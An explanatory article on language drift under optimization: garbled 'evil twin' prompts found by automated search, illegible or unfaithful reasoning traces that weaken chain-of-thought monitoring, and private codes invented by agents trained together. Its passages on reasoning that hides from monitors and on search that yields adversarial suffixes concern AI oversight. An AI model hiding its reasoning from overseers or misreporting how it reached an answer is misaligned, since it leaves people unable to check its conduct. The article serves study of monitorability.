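# Why optimization pressure on language models drifts toward unreadable text

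## What does it mean to optimize text, and when does text count as unreadable?

A language model is a computer program that learns, from a very large body of human writing, to predict how a text continues. At first it writes more or less as people do. Developers and researchers then reward it for correct answers, train it to cooperate with other programs, or search for inputs that make it respond in a chosen way. All of these apply *optimization pressure*, which means that a procedure keeps selecting or training for text that scores higher on some measure of what it achieves. Under that pressure the text often moves away from human language. Researchers call this *language drift* when it happens during training. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) describes it as novel linguistic behaviour that is non-standard or ungrammatical, and sometimes illegible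 to people.

Readability matters in practice because many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read that reasoning, or have a second model read it, to catch misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "unique opportunity for AI safety" and warns that it may be fragile. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines the wider term, *monitorability*, as the degree to which observers can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Written reasoning counts as such evidence only if an observer can understand it.

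### Tokens, probability and perplexity

Models read and write in *tokens*, units that are usually a word or part of a word. "Unreadable" might come out as "un", "read" and "able". At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur gives the probability of the whole text:

p(text) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

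*Perplexity* turns this into a measure of surprise per token, p(text)^(−1/n), where n is the number of tokens.

If a model gives the four tokens in "The dog barked loudly" probabilities of 0.1, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1, their product is 0.00001 and the perplexity is about 18, as if the model had faced 18 equally likely options at every step. Scrambling the words into "loudly dog the barked" might lower the probabilities to 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.0001, which raises the perplexity to about 1,800. Because the products get so small, researchers often report the natural logarithm of the probability instead, which is −11.5 for the sentence and −29.9 for the scramble. Values closer to zero indicate more ordinary text, but the logarithm is a total for the whole text, so a long passage scores lower than a short one of the same quality.

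### Two ways to put text under pressure

One way to optimize text is to change a model's input while keeping the model fixed. A program starts with a string of tokens, swaps a few of them, checks whether the model is now more likely to give the desired response, and keeps the swaps that helped. After many rounds, the result is an *optimized prompt*. Unless a second score rewards fluency, the procedure doesn't favor English over noise.

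The other way changes the model. In *reinforcement learning* the model produces outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the *reward*, and training adjusts the model's internal parameters so that high-reward outputs become more likely. Models that reason in writing first produce a *reasoning trace*, also called a chain of thought, and then an answer. *Outcome-based reinforcement learning* rewards only the final result. (The "RLVR" in Sullivan and Koller's title stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable reward, the common form in which a program can check the answer.) In the version that Sullivan and Koller analyse, a correct final answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. Write x for the prompt, z for the trace and y for the correct answer. The expected reward on that prompt is then the model's total probability of reaching y by any route:

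π(y | x) = Σ_z π(y | x, z) · π(z | x)

The trace affects the score only through the answer it leads to, so a clear trace and a garbled one score the same on average if they lead to the right answer equally often. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the model learns to reproduce worked examples, and every token of an example's reasoning counts towards the score.

Developers can limit how far training moves a model by subtracting a *KL penalty* from the reward. The penalty uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much the model's probabilities differ from those of a *reference model*, a fixed copy usually saved before reinforcement learning. The divergence is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

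*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) describes an early experiment in which a small captioning model was rewarded whenever a listener program used its message to pick the right picture out of two. The original captions had a log probability of about −8.7 under a separate language model. After training without a KL penalty, the messages had a log probability of −442, and one consisted mainly of the word "camping" repeated. With the penalty, the figure was −11.75, and the model described the same picture as "mike is sitting on the tent", which is good English but false, because Mike was not on the tent.

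### Drift in form and drift in meaning

That pair of messages roughly illustrates two kinds of drift that Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish. *Structural drift* is the loss of grammar and fluency, as when a warehouse robot that should report "Two boxes are left on the top shelf" sends "box box top top left" instead. *Semantic drift* changes the meaning while the form stays intact. The same robot might send "The boxes are heavy" because it learned in training to use "heavy" for anything on the top shelf. A supervisor can tell that something is wrong with the garbled report, but might believe the fluent one and send a forklift.

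Lazaridou and colleagues add a subtler kind, *pragmatic drift*, in which a message is fluent and true but the partner takes more from it than a person would. In one of their games, the speaker's message was "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A human could only guess which picture was intended, but the listener trained alongside the speaker chose correctly. This drift can evidently occur even when people wrote the messages. The speaker in that setup could only select from human-written captions, yet once both programs could adjust how they processed the pictures, the trained listener succeeded 96% of the time and human listeners 88%.

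### Unreadable, misleading and absent reasoning

People who worry that they can no longer follow a model's reasoning may mean any of three failures, and the remedies differ. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) separates *legibility* (can a person follow the trace?) from *coverage* (does the trace contain the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output?), and both from *faithfulness* (does the trace reflect what the model actually computed?).

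Reasoning is unreadable when it is written out but a human reader cannot follow it. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a fragment of internal reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5, found during an evaluation by the testing organization METR, in which one complete line is "Ear illusions." The text around it consists of stray punctuation and a remark about final code steps. Such a trace has low legibility, but it may still have perfect coverage. Under the definitions of Emmons and colleagues, a trace in an unknown code has perfect coverage if an expert who decoded it would find every step there.

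Misleading reasoning is readable but misreports how the model got its answer, so a better translator would not help. Researchers can't measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can fully interpret a model's internal computation, but they can plant a cause for an answer and see whether the trace mentions it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) did this by slipping hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched its answer to match a hint, its trace mentioned the hint only about one time in four, according to the summary in Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026).

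Absent reasoning is reasoning that the model never writes down. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that models write notes to themselves because they can do only a limited amount of work on a problem in a single step of computation. The model writes down an intermediate result and reads it back in to continue. A model that can do more in one step needs fewer notes. In September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with "recurrent depth", a design that lets a model do more in each step. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. This suggests that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning.

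Models have nonetheless quickly become able to do more without writing out their reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes from pre-deployment tests that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reported that in the institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems with no written working that would take a strong student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better reasoning without a trace both to some architectural changes and to lower perplexity in the base model, which means the base model predicts text better.

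### How researchers measure readability

Sullivan and Koller define language drift as the expected KL divergence between human language and the model's output. Nobody can compute this divergence, because nobody has the full probability distribution of human language. Every measure in use is therefore a proxy, and different proxies sometimes give conflicting results.

Perplexity under a reference model is the easiest measure to use at scale, since a program can calculate it for millions of texts. It will flag "box box top top left" but pass "The boxes are heavy", because nothing in that sentence is unusual. It can also err in the opposite direction, giving a bad score to dense notation or dialect that a competent reader understands easily. The score depends on the reference model, so a text that scores badly under a model trained on news articles may score well under one trained on computer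 code.

A cruder method is to count the share of tokens in another script, such as Chinese characters in the reasoning that follows an English question. The count is objective, but it is doubtful that it measures drift. Bilingual people routinely switch languages mid-sentence, and Sullivan and Koller leave open how far language mixing in models departs from human language. A trace in flawless Chinese is readable to anyone who reads Chinese. The count would also miss unreadable text made of English words, such as "Ear illusions."

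Ratings come closer to what people mean by "readable." Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote a rubric that runs from 0 (gibberish, or a different language from the prompt) to 4 (easy to follow throughout), and had Gemini 2.5 Pro apply it. When they tested this rater on reasoning they had deliberately damaged, for instance by encoding it or rewriting it in a fictional language, legibility fell from nearly 100% of the maximum to between 0 and 50%. They then rated real reasoning traces from five models on hard problems the models had solved. Legibility ranged from 97.3% for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These results are reassuring for 2025 models on benchmark questions, but Emmons and colleagues caution that traces outside benchmarks may fail in ways the rater was not tested on, and they did not test models that were trying to evade a reader.

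*What counts as illegible reasoning?*, a LessWrong post, describes difficulty in reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and sets out limits of using a language model as a judge to detect it. Scores can differ between judges, and a judge may mark text as illegible because of Chinese tokens that make sense in context. Human raters avoid some of these problems, but they are slow and expensive, and they can wrongly believe they have followed a fluent argument.

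Some researchers test whether a reader can use the text instead of asking for opinions about it. Sullivan and Koller cut each trace at ten evenly spaced points and gave the partial traces to three small models, without the original question. These readers had to guess which answer the first model went on to submit. They were scored on whether their guess matched that answer, so a clear trace that led to a wrong answer still counted as readable. The readers were also trained, however, and have presumably drifted as well. Sullivan and Koller average over all three because different models are unlikely to have drifted in the same way.

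Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) argue in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* that earlier work defines legibility inconsistently. They instead test whether a weaker model can finish a problem correctly from part of a stronger model's trace, using about 84,000 traces from 12 models. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, ranked first on accuracy but eleventh on this test, though it had scored 99.7% for legibility in work by Emmons and colleagues. Both results can be right, because a terse trace may be easy for a capable reader to follow line by line and still leave out steps that a weak reader needs. This kind of test therefore rewards thoroughness as well as clarity. Two small models used as weak readers put the 12 models in nearly the same order, and somewhat stronger readers largely agreed with them. A muddled trace can still score well if it happens to state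 the answer early. To check for this, Roytburg and colleagues discarded partial traces in which the correct answer had already appeared, and the ranking stayed broadly similar.

### Four cases

Unreadable text turns up in four situations, and in each it helps to ask who has to understand the text. The first two are automated prompt search and outcome-based training. The third is *emergent communication*, in which agents develop signals because they are rewarded for success at a shared task. In the standard game, described in *Towards More Human-Like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023), a sender sees a target picture and writes a message, and a receiver must pick the target out of a set. The fourth is compression to save tokens, where drift may not require training. Sullivan and Koller cite work by Zhu and colleagues, who used prompting alone to get text that language models could read but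 people could not. None of the scores below depends on a human reader unless somebody adds that requirement.

| Case | What is optimized | For what score | Who has to understand the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts found by search | The input tokens; the model stays fixed | How likely the model is to respond in the chosen way | The target model |
| Messages between agents trained together | The agents, and through them their messages | Success at the shared task | The partner agent |
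| Reasoning traces under outcome-based training | The model, and through it the trace | Correctness of the final answer | The model itself, as it writes the answer |
| Shortened prompts and reasoning | The text, or the model that writes it | Task performance with fewer tokens | The model that works from the shortened text |

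## Why do prompts found by automated search look like gibberish?

Prompt search is the simplest of the four cases because the model stays fixed and only the text changes. One harmless use is replacing a lost prompt. Given a hundred answers that a language model wrote, a program can search for a prompt that makes the same model likely to write them again. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of search in *Prompts have evil twins* and mostly got prompts that nobody could read. They called the results "evil twins" because the prompts did nearly the same job as the original but were unintelligible.

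### When do two prompts do the same job?

A prompt makes some answers likely and others unlikely. Melamed and colleagues count two prompts as close if they make the same answers likely, whatever the prompts themselves look like. If p* is the original prompt and p is a candidate, the distance between them is the KL divergence between the two sets of answer probabilities:

d(p*, p) = average of [log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p)], over answers d that the model writes in response to p*

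In practice, they sample answers to the original prompt and check how likely the model is to write each one after the original prompt and after the candidate. If an answer has a log probability of −100 after the original and −104 after the candidate, the difference is 4. The average difference across the sampled answers estimates the distance.

The first term stays the same whatever the candidate is. The candidate with the smallest estimated distance is therefore also the one that maximizes

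log P(d₁ | p) + log P(d₂ | p) + … + log P(dₙ | p)

Automated search solves a maximum-likelihood problem by looking for the prompt that makes the observed answers most probable. The objective does not include the probability of the prompt itself.

### Searching one token at a time

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ ten-token prompts, so no program can try them all. Melamed and colleagues use an existing method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient. In each round, it uses a gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would improve the score most at each position. The estimate is rough because tokens can't change by small amounts, so the program measures the true score of a selection of single-token swaps and keeps the best.

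Editing a prompt one swap at a time probably contributes to the gibberish. To get from "How do stars form?" to "Describe star formation", a program has to pass through mixtures such as "Describe do stars form?" If one of these mixtures scores better than every prompt one swap away, the search can get stuck there.

The search can begin with arbitrary tokens (a "cold start") or with a readable guess (a "warm start"). For the warm starts in this study, GPT-4 used the sampled answers to suggest five short prompts that could have produced them, and the program picked one at random.

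### How well the garbled prompts work

One of the original prompts was "Describe the star formation process." GPT-4's guess was "What leads to the creation of new stars?", at a distance of 16.3. The search found "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect", at a distance of 4.4. This means a typical answer to the original prompt is about 80 times less likely after the garbled prompt and about 12 million times less likely after the readable one. Spread over a 200-token answer, those factors would be roughly 2% and 8% per token, so GPT-4's question is not a bad guess. But it asks what leads to new stars, while the original asks for a description of a process, and the distance reflects such differences.

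The main experiment used Vicuna-7B, a small open model, with 100 prompts from a public set of instructions and 100 sampled answers for each prompt. The warm-started search got closer to the original than GPT-4's guess on 92% of the prompts, and the cold-started search did so on 54%. GPT-4 received no scores for its guesses, whereas the search scored every swap it tried, so the comparison does not show that gibberish is better than English in general. The search also did not always succeed. For the statement "I started eating healthier", it never got below a distance of about 18. For a question about the phrase "I see not the waves but the hand of God", the warm-started search returned GPT-4's readable wording unchanged.

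The garbled prompts often worked on other models too. Melamed and colleagues gave the 100 prompts they had found with Vicuna-7B to 13 other models and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 3. Gemini Pro's answers got the top grade on 75 prompts, compared with 71 for Vicuna-7B itself. Only Claude 3 Haiku, with 36, fell below half. This test is looser than the distance, because an answer could get a 3 if the model recognized "stars" and guessed the rest. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. The same kind of search can also produce adversarial suffixes, which are strings that defeat a model's safety training when added to a harmful request.

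### Does the search have to end in gibberish?

Melamed and colleagues tried two ways to make the results easier to read. One was a fluency penalty, which adds a cost for unlikely prompts to the quantity that the search minimizes:

L(p) = −(1/n) Σ log P(dᵢ | p) − γ log P(p)

(The paper prints a plus sign before γ, which would favour unlikely prompts, but its description of the penalty fits the minus sign.) The paper sets γ to 0.05. A garbled prompt with a log probability of −120 therefore receives a penalty 4 larger than a readable one at −40, but the search can still choose it if it fits the answers better by more than 4.

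The other change, vocabulary pruning, barred the search from using the roughly 15,000 of the model's 32,000 tokens that did not occur in a collection of English text. The results for "When were atomic weapons first used?" show what each version tends to produce.

| Search | GPT-4's guess, used as the start | Part of the prompt it found | Distance at start and end | Prompts on which it beat GPT-4 |
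|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | None | "nuclearęż использова" | End: 7.5 | 54% |
| Warm start | "Explain the events of the first ever atomic bombing in Hiroshima in 1945" | "first ever atomic wsaporiffs" | 28.3 → 4.4 | 92% |
| Warm start with fluency penalty | "Describe the first instance when atomic weapons were used" | "when atomic weapons född used" | 6.3 → 0.7 | 81% |
| Warm start with pruned vocabulary | "Discuss the first use of atomic weapons in history" | "Years first use ob atomic weaponsandal aws" | 12.3 → 2.4 | 94% |

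Pruning did not measurably worsen the results. The foreign letters and symbols are therefore not essential, but without them the string is still gibberish in familiar letters. The fluency penalty did worsen the results, since the unpenalized warm start came closer to the original on 70% of the prompts. The penalized search still beat GPT-4's guess on 81%, so it kept most of the advantage over an unscored guess. But the penalized prompts were only somewhat more fluent, so this test can't settle how much worse a fully readable prompt would do.

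Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *RLPROMPT*, produced gibberish prompts without swapping tokens or using gradients from the target model. They added a trainable layer to a small, frozen language model and used reinforcement learning to make it write prompts that earned a high reward. One task was to flip the sentiment of restaurant reviews while keeping the rest of their content, and one prompt learned for it was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". The prompt-writing model had been trained on ordinary text, so it could presumably have written fluent prompts, but the reward did not favour them.

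When Deng and colleagues restricted that model to fluent choices, the average perplexity of its prompts fell from about 254,000 to 82, and the score for preserving content fell from 72.1 to 52.4. Three prompts written by people averaged 64.2 on the same measure, so there were evidently better readable prompts than the restricted search found. The search may have missed them because it was limited to five tokens.

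The *RLPROMPT* prompts also transferred between models, usually better from small models to large ones than the other way round. Melamed and colleagues found the opposite in the Pythia family of models. The two studies used different tasks and measures of success, and neither study explains the conflict.

A more recent explanation starts from what the usual score omits. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, consider the problem of finding a question q that leads to a known answer a. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the question given the answer is proportional to

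P(a | q) × P(q)

The first factor measures how likely the question makes the answer, and the second measures how likely the question itself is as text. Ordinary prompt search maximizes only the first. Many strings score well on it, and since far more strings are unreadable than readable, the search usually finds an unreadable one.

Putting P(q) back into the score helps, but Nando Tezoh and colleagues found that it is not enough. On 371 questions and answers, with a one-billion-parameter model, greedy search from random tokens still returned strings such as "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel" for the answer "Roger Federer". Starting the search with a readable question, written by a second model trained to produce questions from answers, made the results much more fluent, but they also became less likely than the original human questions to yield the right answer.

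The method they propose starts from the same readable text but replaces greedy search with sampling. It tries small random edits and accepts each with a probability that is higher for edits that raise the product of the two factors. For Federer it produced "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page". The question is odd, but a reader can tell what it is about. On average, the sampled questions were slightly less likely than the human ones to get the right answer.

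A language model judge rated the sampled question the most plausible of four candidates in 329 of 371 cases. The searches that produced the other three had all started from random tokens, which favors the new method. When greedy search with the P(q) term started from readable text, it came reasonably close to the new method on both factors. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026), which searches for prompts that change a model's persona, also reports that starting from a readable sentence keeps the results closer to natural language. Gibberish thus has at least two causes here, a score that ignores readability and a search that starts far from readable text.

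### What the prompts are made of

Fragments such as "wsaporiffs" are hard to analyse because tokens are often parts of words. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, avoided this problem by training a small model on children's stories with one token per word. One sentence in their data was "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." Its optimized twin begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles Wee Table" and ends "waved glanced dancers." It consists of real words, including "Tom", but has no recognizable grammar or story.

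They also searched for twins with 17 open models of up to three billion parameters. To see which tokens mattered, they deleted each one in turn and measured how far the model's responses moved. A single token usually dominated, most often a punctuation mark or a noun, as in natural prompts. Deleting the final full stop from the garbled sentence about Tom moved the responses by 16.23, compared with 2.75 for "Bee", the next most influential word. Deleting the full stop from the original moved them by 14.80. The full stop has such a large effect partly because the model predicts the next token directly after reading it, and a full stop signals that a new sentence is about to start.

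Garbled prompts differ from English in how often they use each token. In ordinary text, a few words such as "the" are very common and most are rare. Melamed and colleagues measured this with normalized entropy, which equals 1 when a set of prompts uses all its tokens equally often. For the story model, it was 0.71 for natural prompts and 0.90 for garbled ones. For Pythia-1.4B, whose training data they could also examine, the figures were 0.80 and 0.93. The garbled prompts tended to use tokens that are rare in training text. This may be because models have learned less about rare tokens, so those tokens may change the output more during the search, but Melamed and colleagues did not test this.

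### How models process them

A garbled prompt and its readable equivalent lead to similar answers but produce different activity inside the model. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, compared human and machine-made prompts for recalling facts, using two of Meta's OPT models. The larger model was better at naming a place's continent when given "X Antarctica = sequelsStationrough Y", where X is the place and Y the answer, than when given sensible wordings such as "X belongs to the continent of Y". Across tasks, that model answered 28.8% of questions correctly with human prompts and 46.1% with garbled ones, even though the garbled prompts had a perplexity of about 30,000, compared with 400 for the human prompts. The search could learn from up to 1,000 example facts per task, an advantage the human prompts did not have.

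Kervadec and colleagues then recorded which internal units each prompt activated. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in activated units was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same type, but only 13 to 26 between prompts of different types. In the smaller model, the units typical of garbled prompts responded to computer code and symbols, while the units typical of human prompts responded to ordinary words. This contrast was weaker in the larger model.

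The 2025 work by Melamed and colleagues supports the finding that garbled and natural prompts look different inside a model. A simple classifier that saw only a few activations could tell them apart with high accuracy. In the instruction-tuned models, which had extra training to follow requests, the internal predictions for a garbled prompt and its natural twin started out similar, drifted apart in the middle layers and came together again in the last few. Switching off the activations that best distinguished the two types usually harmed performance on both about equally, so these differences do not mean that separate parts of the model process garbled text.

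Untrained models do not respond to gibberish this way. Kervadec and colleagues repeated their search on three untrained copies of the larger OPT model, and the resulting token prompts scored 0% in nearly every case. Models acquire whatever makes garbled prompts effective while learning to predict ordinary text from the web. Kervadec and colleagues say they cannot explain why the prompts work.

### Do the odd tokens matter?

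Garbled prompts seem to depend on nearly all their tokens, not just a few recognizable words. In a 2023 paper, Melamed and colleagues tested this by replacing individual tokens with the model's marker for an unknown word. The replacements changed the model's responses more for garbled prompts than for natural ones.

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) found more mixed results in *Evil twins are not that evil*. They searched for ten-token prompts that made a model produce a particular continuation, then deleted as many tokens as they could without changing the continuation. For Pythia-6.9B, they could remove only about 20% of the tokens. They then tried replacing each remaining token with each of 10,000 common alternatives. About three quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation intact. Half had 15 or fewer, and these substitutes tended to have related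 meanings, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Other tokens, which they call fillers, could be replaced with hundreds of unrelated ones.

Deleting a filler in this sense still changes the output, perhaps because the filler holds a position or keeps other tokens apart. In 2025, Melamed and colleagues overstated this work by citing it as evidence that the prompts consist largely of filler with minimal effect. The replacement tests conflict less than they seem to. Hundreds of common substitutes for a token may leave the output unchanged even when the unknown-word marker, itself an unusual input, does not. The tests also use different measures. Rakotonirina and colleagues checked whether the model's most likely continuation stayed the same, while the 2023 distance changes with any shift in the probabilities.

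Natural prompts contained more tokens that could be removed than garbled ones did. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete 61% of the tokens in ordinary sentences without changing the continuation. Those sentences were about four times as long as the garbled prompts, which leaves more to cut, but English also has many small words that a model can often do without. From the garbled prompts found with one instruction-tuned model, OLMo-7B-Instruct, they could delete only 0.4 tokens out of ten on average.

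The strings also retain some ordinary meaning. In one garbled prompt, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the continuation from "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". The four researchers could often pick out the important tokens after seeing what the model wrote. Token order also matters, since shuffling every token except the last almost completely destroyed the continuation.

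### Can models learn from garbled text?

In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) changed the goal of the search to finding garbled strings that two small models could translate back into a given English text. For example, "EcoGardens launched a new sustainable packaging initiative" became a long string that starts "EcoGardenslaz proceeded thus" and includes "nouvelles packstoff". They then gave other models garbled texts about invented facts, which no model could already know, and asked questions about them in normal English.

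GPT-4o answered 98% of these questions correctly from the English texts and 88% from the garbled ones. It answered only 61% correctly when the researchers shuffled the original words and inserted special characters, so the search preserved more than the keywords. Garbling reduced accuracy more on simple mathematics problems, from 95% to 53%, perhaps because longer texts with several linked quantities are harder to garble without losing information.

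Models could also learn from such text. Duan and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers, shortened and garbled the instructions, and left the answers in English. They fine-tuned three models on the result and compared them with copies trained on the readable instructions. A judge preferred the models trained on garbled instructions 49.7% of the time on average, practically a tie. Models trained on random tokens in place of instructions did clearly worse.

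The tie probably overstates how much the models learned from the garbled instructions, because models can learn a lot from the readable answers alone. On a separate set of benchmark questions, Gemma-2-9B scored 60.5% after training with either readable or garbled instructions, and 58.2% after training with none. The much larger Llama-3-70B scored 76.0% with readable instructions, 74.8% with garbled ones and 63.1% with none, so the garbled instructions contained information useful for training, at least for that model.

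It is doubtful how far these strings count as a language of their own. They inevitably keep some of the original words, and when Duan and colleagues barred those words from the search, the results were much worse. They also deleted tokens from the garbled mathematics problems and found that the model they tested relied mostly on words left over from the English.

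## Why do agents trained to talk to each other stop using human language?

When two agents train together, the listener changes along with the speaker, whereas in prompt search the model that reads the text stays the same. The listener can learn to respond correctly to whatever the speaker sends, so the words do not have to keep their human meanings.

### Why a private code earns as much as English

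Suppose a speaker and a listener play a game with five objects (a ball, a book, a cup, a hat and a key) and the five English words for them. In each round the speaker sees one object, chosen at random, and sends one word. The listener then picks an object. Both agents earn 1 point if the listener picks the object the speaker saw, and nothing otherwise.

A speaker that uses a different word for each object can choose any of five words for the ball, any of the remaining four for the book, and so on. That gives 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible codes. Each code has a listener that decodes it perfectly, and every such pair gets the maximum score. Only one of the codes is English, so if training favours none of them in advance, a pair that starts from random behaviour has a 1 in 120 chance of ending up with it.

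The average reward makes the symmetry explicit:

R = ⅕ × Σ S(w | o) × L(o | w), summed over all objects o and words w

Here S(w | o) is the probability that the speaker sends word w for object o, and L(o | w) is the probability that the listener picks object o after receiving word w. If both agents swap the roles of "ball" and "hat", the sum contains the same terms in a different order, so R stays the same.

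If the listener understands only English and cannot learn, English becomes the only code that gets the full reward. A speaker that swaps "ball" and "hat" fails on two objects out of five, so its average reward drops to 0.6.

The symmetry explains why the reward does not return agents to English, but not why they would leave it. A pair that used the five words perfectly would lose points if the speaker changed its code before the listener learned the change. But real agents make mistakes, and training rewards any change that fixes one, whether or not it is good English. They also have spare words. If the vocabulary included "zop", the listener could learn to pick the ball for it without losing points, and the speaker could then start using it.

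Something similar seems to happen to models that reason alone. Sullivan and Koller trained copies of the same model on the same task with different random seeds, and the copies became less legible to each other.

### Facebook's negotiating chatbots

The best-known case is *Deal or No Deal* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), in which chatbots bargained over books, hats and balls. Each bot had its own point values for the items, totaling 10, and both bots got nothing if they failed to agree. The bots first learned to imitate people from 5,808 human dialogues. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for the points they won.

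In the published version, Lewis and colleagues updated only one bot during this second stage because they had found that updating both led the bots away from human language. They also trained the learning bot on human dialogues again after every four rounds of reinforcement learning. With these safeguards, the bot stayed close to English. Its perplexity on messages written by people rose only from 5.47 to 5.86, and some of that rise may reflect a different bargaining strategy. It still scored higher than a bot that only imitated people, averaging 7.1 points compared with 4.2.

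The paper mentions the drift in one sentence. The public noticed it through a few lines of dialogue between two drifting bots, in which one repeated "to me to me to me" and the other replied "i can i i i everything else". In the summer of 2017, newspapers reported that Facebook had shut the bots down in alarm. Lewis told the fact-checking site Snopes that there had been no panic and that the project continued. The researchers wanted bots that could talk to people, so they stopped the runs in which the English had broken down and rewarded the bots for using English correctly.

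Facebook had already described the drift in its own announcement in June. Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI after bots invent own* (2017) adds that the bots were a research project, not a feature released to users. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017) mocked the panic but wrongly attributed the strange text to a software bug. By Lewis's account, the bots had learned to do what they were rewarded for, which did not include using English.

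The meaning of the strange lines is less clear. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) translates one as "I'll have three, and you have everything else" and describes the bots' language as an efficient shorthand. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, suggested in 2017 that a bot might repeat a word five times to ask for five items. But none of these accounts describes a test of whether the partner's choices depended on the number of repetitions. The reward also counted only the points in the final deal, so the bots had no particular reason to be brief.

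### Codes invented from scratch

Agents that have never seen English can invent codes that work perfectly in training but are unlike any human language. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), Kottur, Moura and colleagues used 64 objects that differed in colour, shape and style. One agent, the answerer, saw an object, and another, the questioner, had to find out two of its properties, such as colour and shape. They exchanged single symbols over two rounds, and then the questioner guessed.

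Kottur and colleagues trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest. The agents scored perfectly on the training objects in all three versions of the game, but their codes differed.

| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Could the answerer remember earlier rounds? | The code that resulted | Success on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | The answerer mostly ignored the question and sent a pair of symbols that stood for the whole object | 25.6% |
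| 3 | 12 | Yes | Symbols changed their meaning depending on the question and the round | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | Each symbol had a stable meaning for a given question | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, the answerer could use the code as a list of arbitrary names for objects. Both "14, 31" and "40, 1" meant a filled red triangle. Such a list has no entry for an object the agents have never seen. In the most restricted version, the answerer couldn't tell the first round from the second, so its reply to a given question had to mean the same thing in both. The questioner used "X" to ask for the colour, and the reply "1" always meant blue.

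Kottur and colleagues reduced the vocabulary and removed the memory in the same step, so their results do not show how much each change contributed. The final code resembled language only in that it combined reusable parts, and a person would still need a 15-entry dictionary to read it.

Invented codes can also be much longer than necessary. In human languages, common words tend to be short. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, tested whether the same is true when a speaker and a listener invent names for 1,000 inputs, some far more frequent than others. The agents had 40 symbols and could use up to 30 in a message. Weighted by input frequency, their messages averaged 29.4 symbols, and the most frequent inputs got the longest ones. The shortest possible code would have averaged 2.3 symbols, and the corresponding average for common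 English words was 3.7 letters.

Chaabouni and colleagues traced the long messages to the listener. Untrained speakers didn't favor long messages, but long messages produced more distinct internal states in untrained listeners than shorter codes did, which presumably made them easier to tell apart. Training didn't penalize extra symbols, so nothing pushed the speaker to shorten its messages. When they added a small penalty per symbol, the average message length fell to 7.2 symbols and frequent inputs got shorter messages. However, fewer speaker-listener pairs learned to communicate, and with a high enough penalty none did.

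Drift therefore does not always lead to shorthand. The long messages also kept repeating the same symbols, somewhat like the "to me to me" of the Facebook bots. This makes it more plausible that the bots' repetition was not efficient, although Chaabouni and colleagues used small networks of an older design and the two tasks have little in common.

### Agents that start with fluent English

The picture game of Lazaridou and colleagues shows in more detail what happens to agents that begin with good English. It used clip-art scenes of two children, Jenny and Mike, each scene with about six human captions. The speaker earned 1 point if the listener picked the right picture out of two and lost 1 point otherwise. In some runs the listener learned together with the speaker, while in others it had already learned from human captions and did not change during the game.

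Lazaridou and colleagues then showed the speakers' messages to people and collected 400 choices for each speaker. They also measured structural and semantic drift automatically. For structural drift, they used a message's log probability. For semantic drift, they used a captioning model that could see the target picture, and they counted how many of the message's words also occurred in human captions of that picture. They estimated pragmatic drift from the gap between the trained listener's success and people's.

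The table shows results on the harder pairs of pictures, for speakers whose listener learned with them.

| Speaker | Success with its trained listener | Success with people | Log probability of the message | Log probability given the picture | Word overlap with human captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning model, no training on the game | 77% | 78% | −8.6 | −7.7 | 0.73 |
| Trained on the game, no KL penalty | 82% | 62% | −442 | −279.6 | 0.33 |
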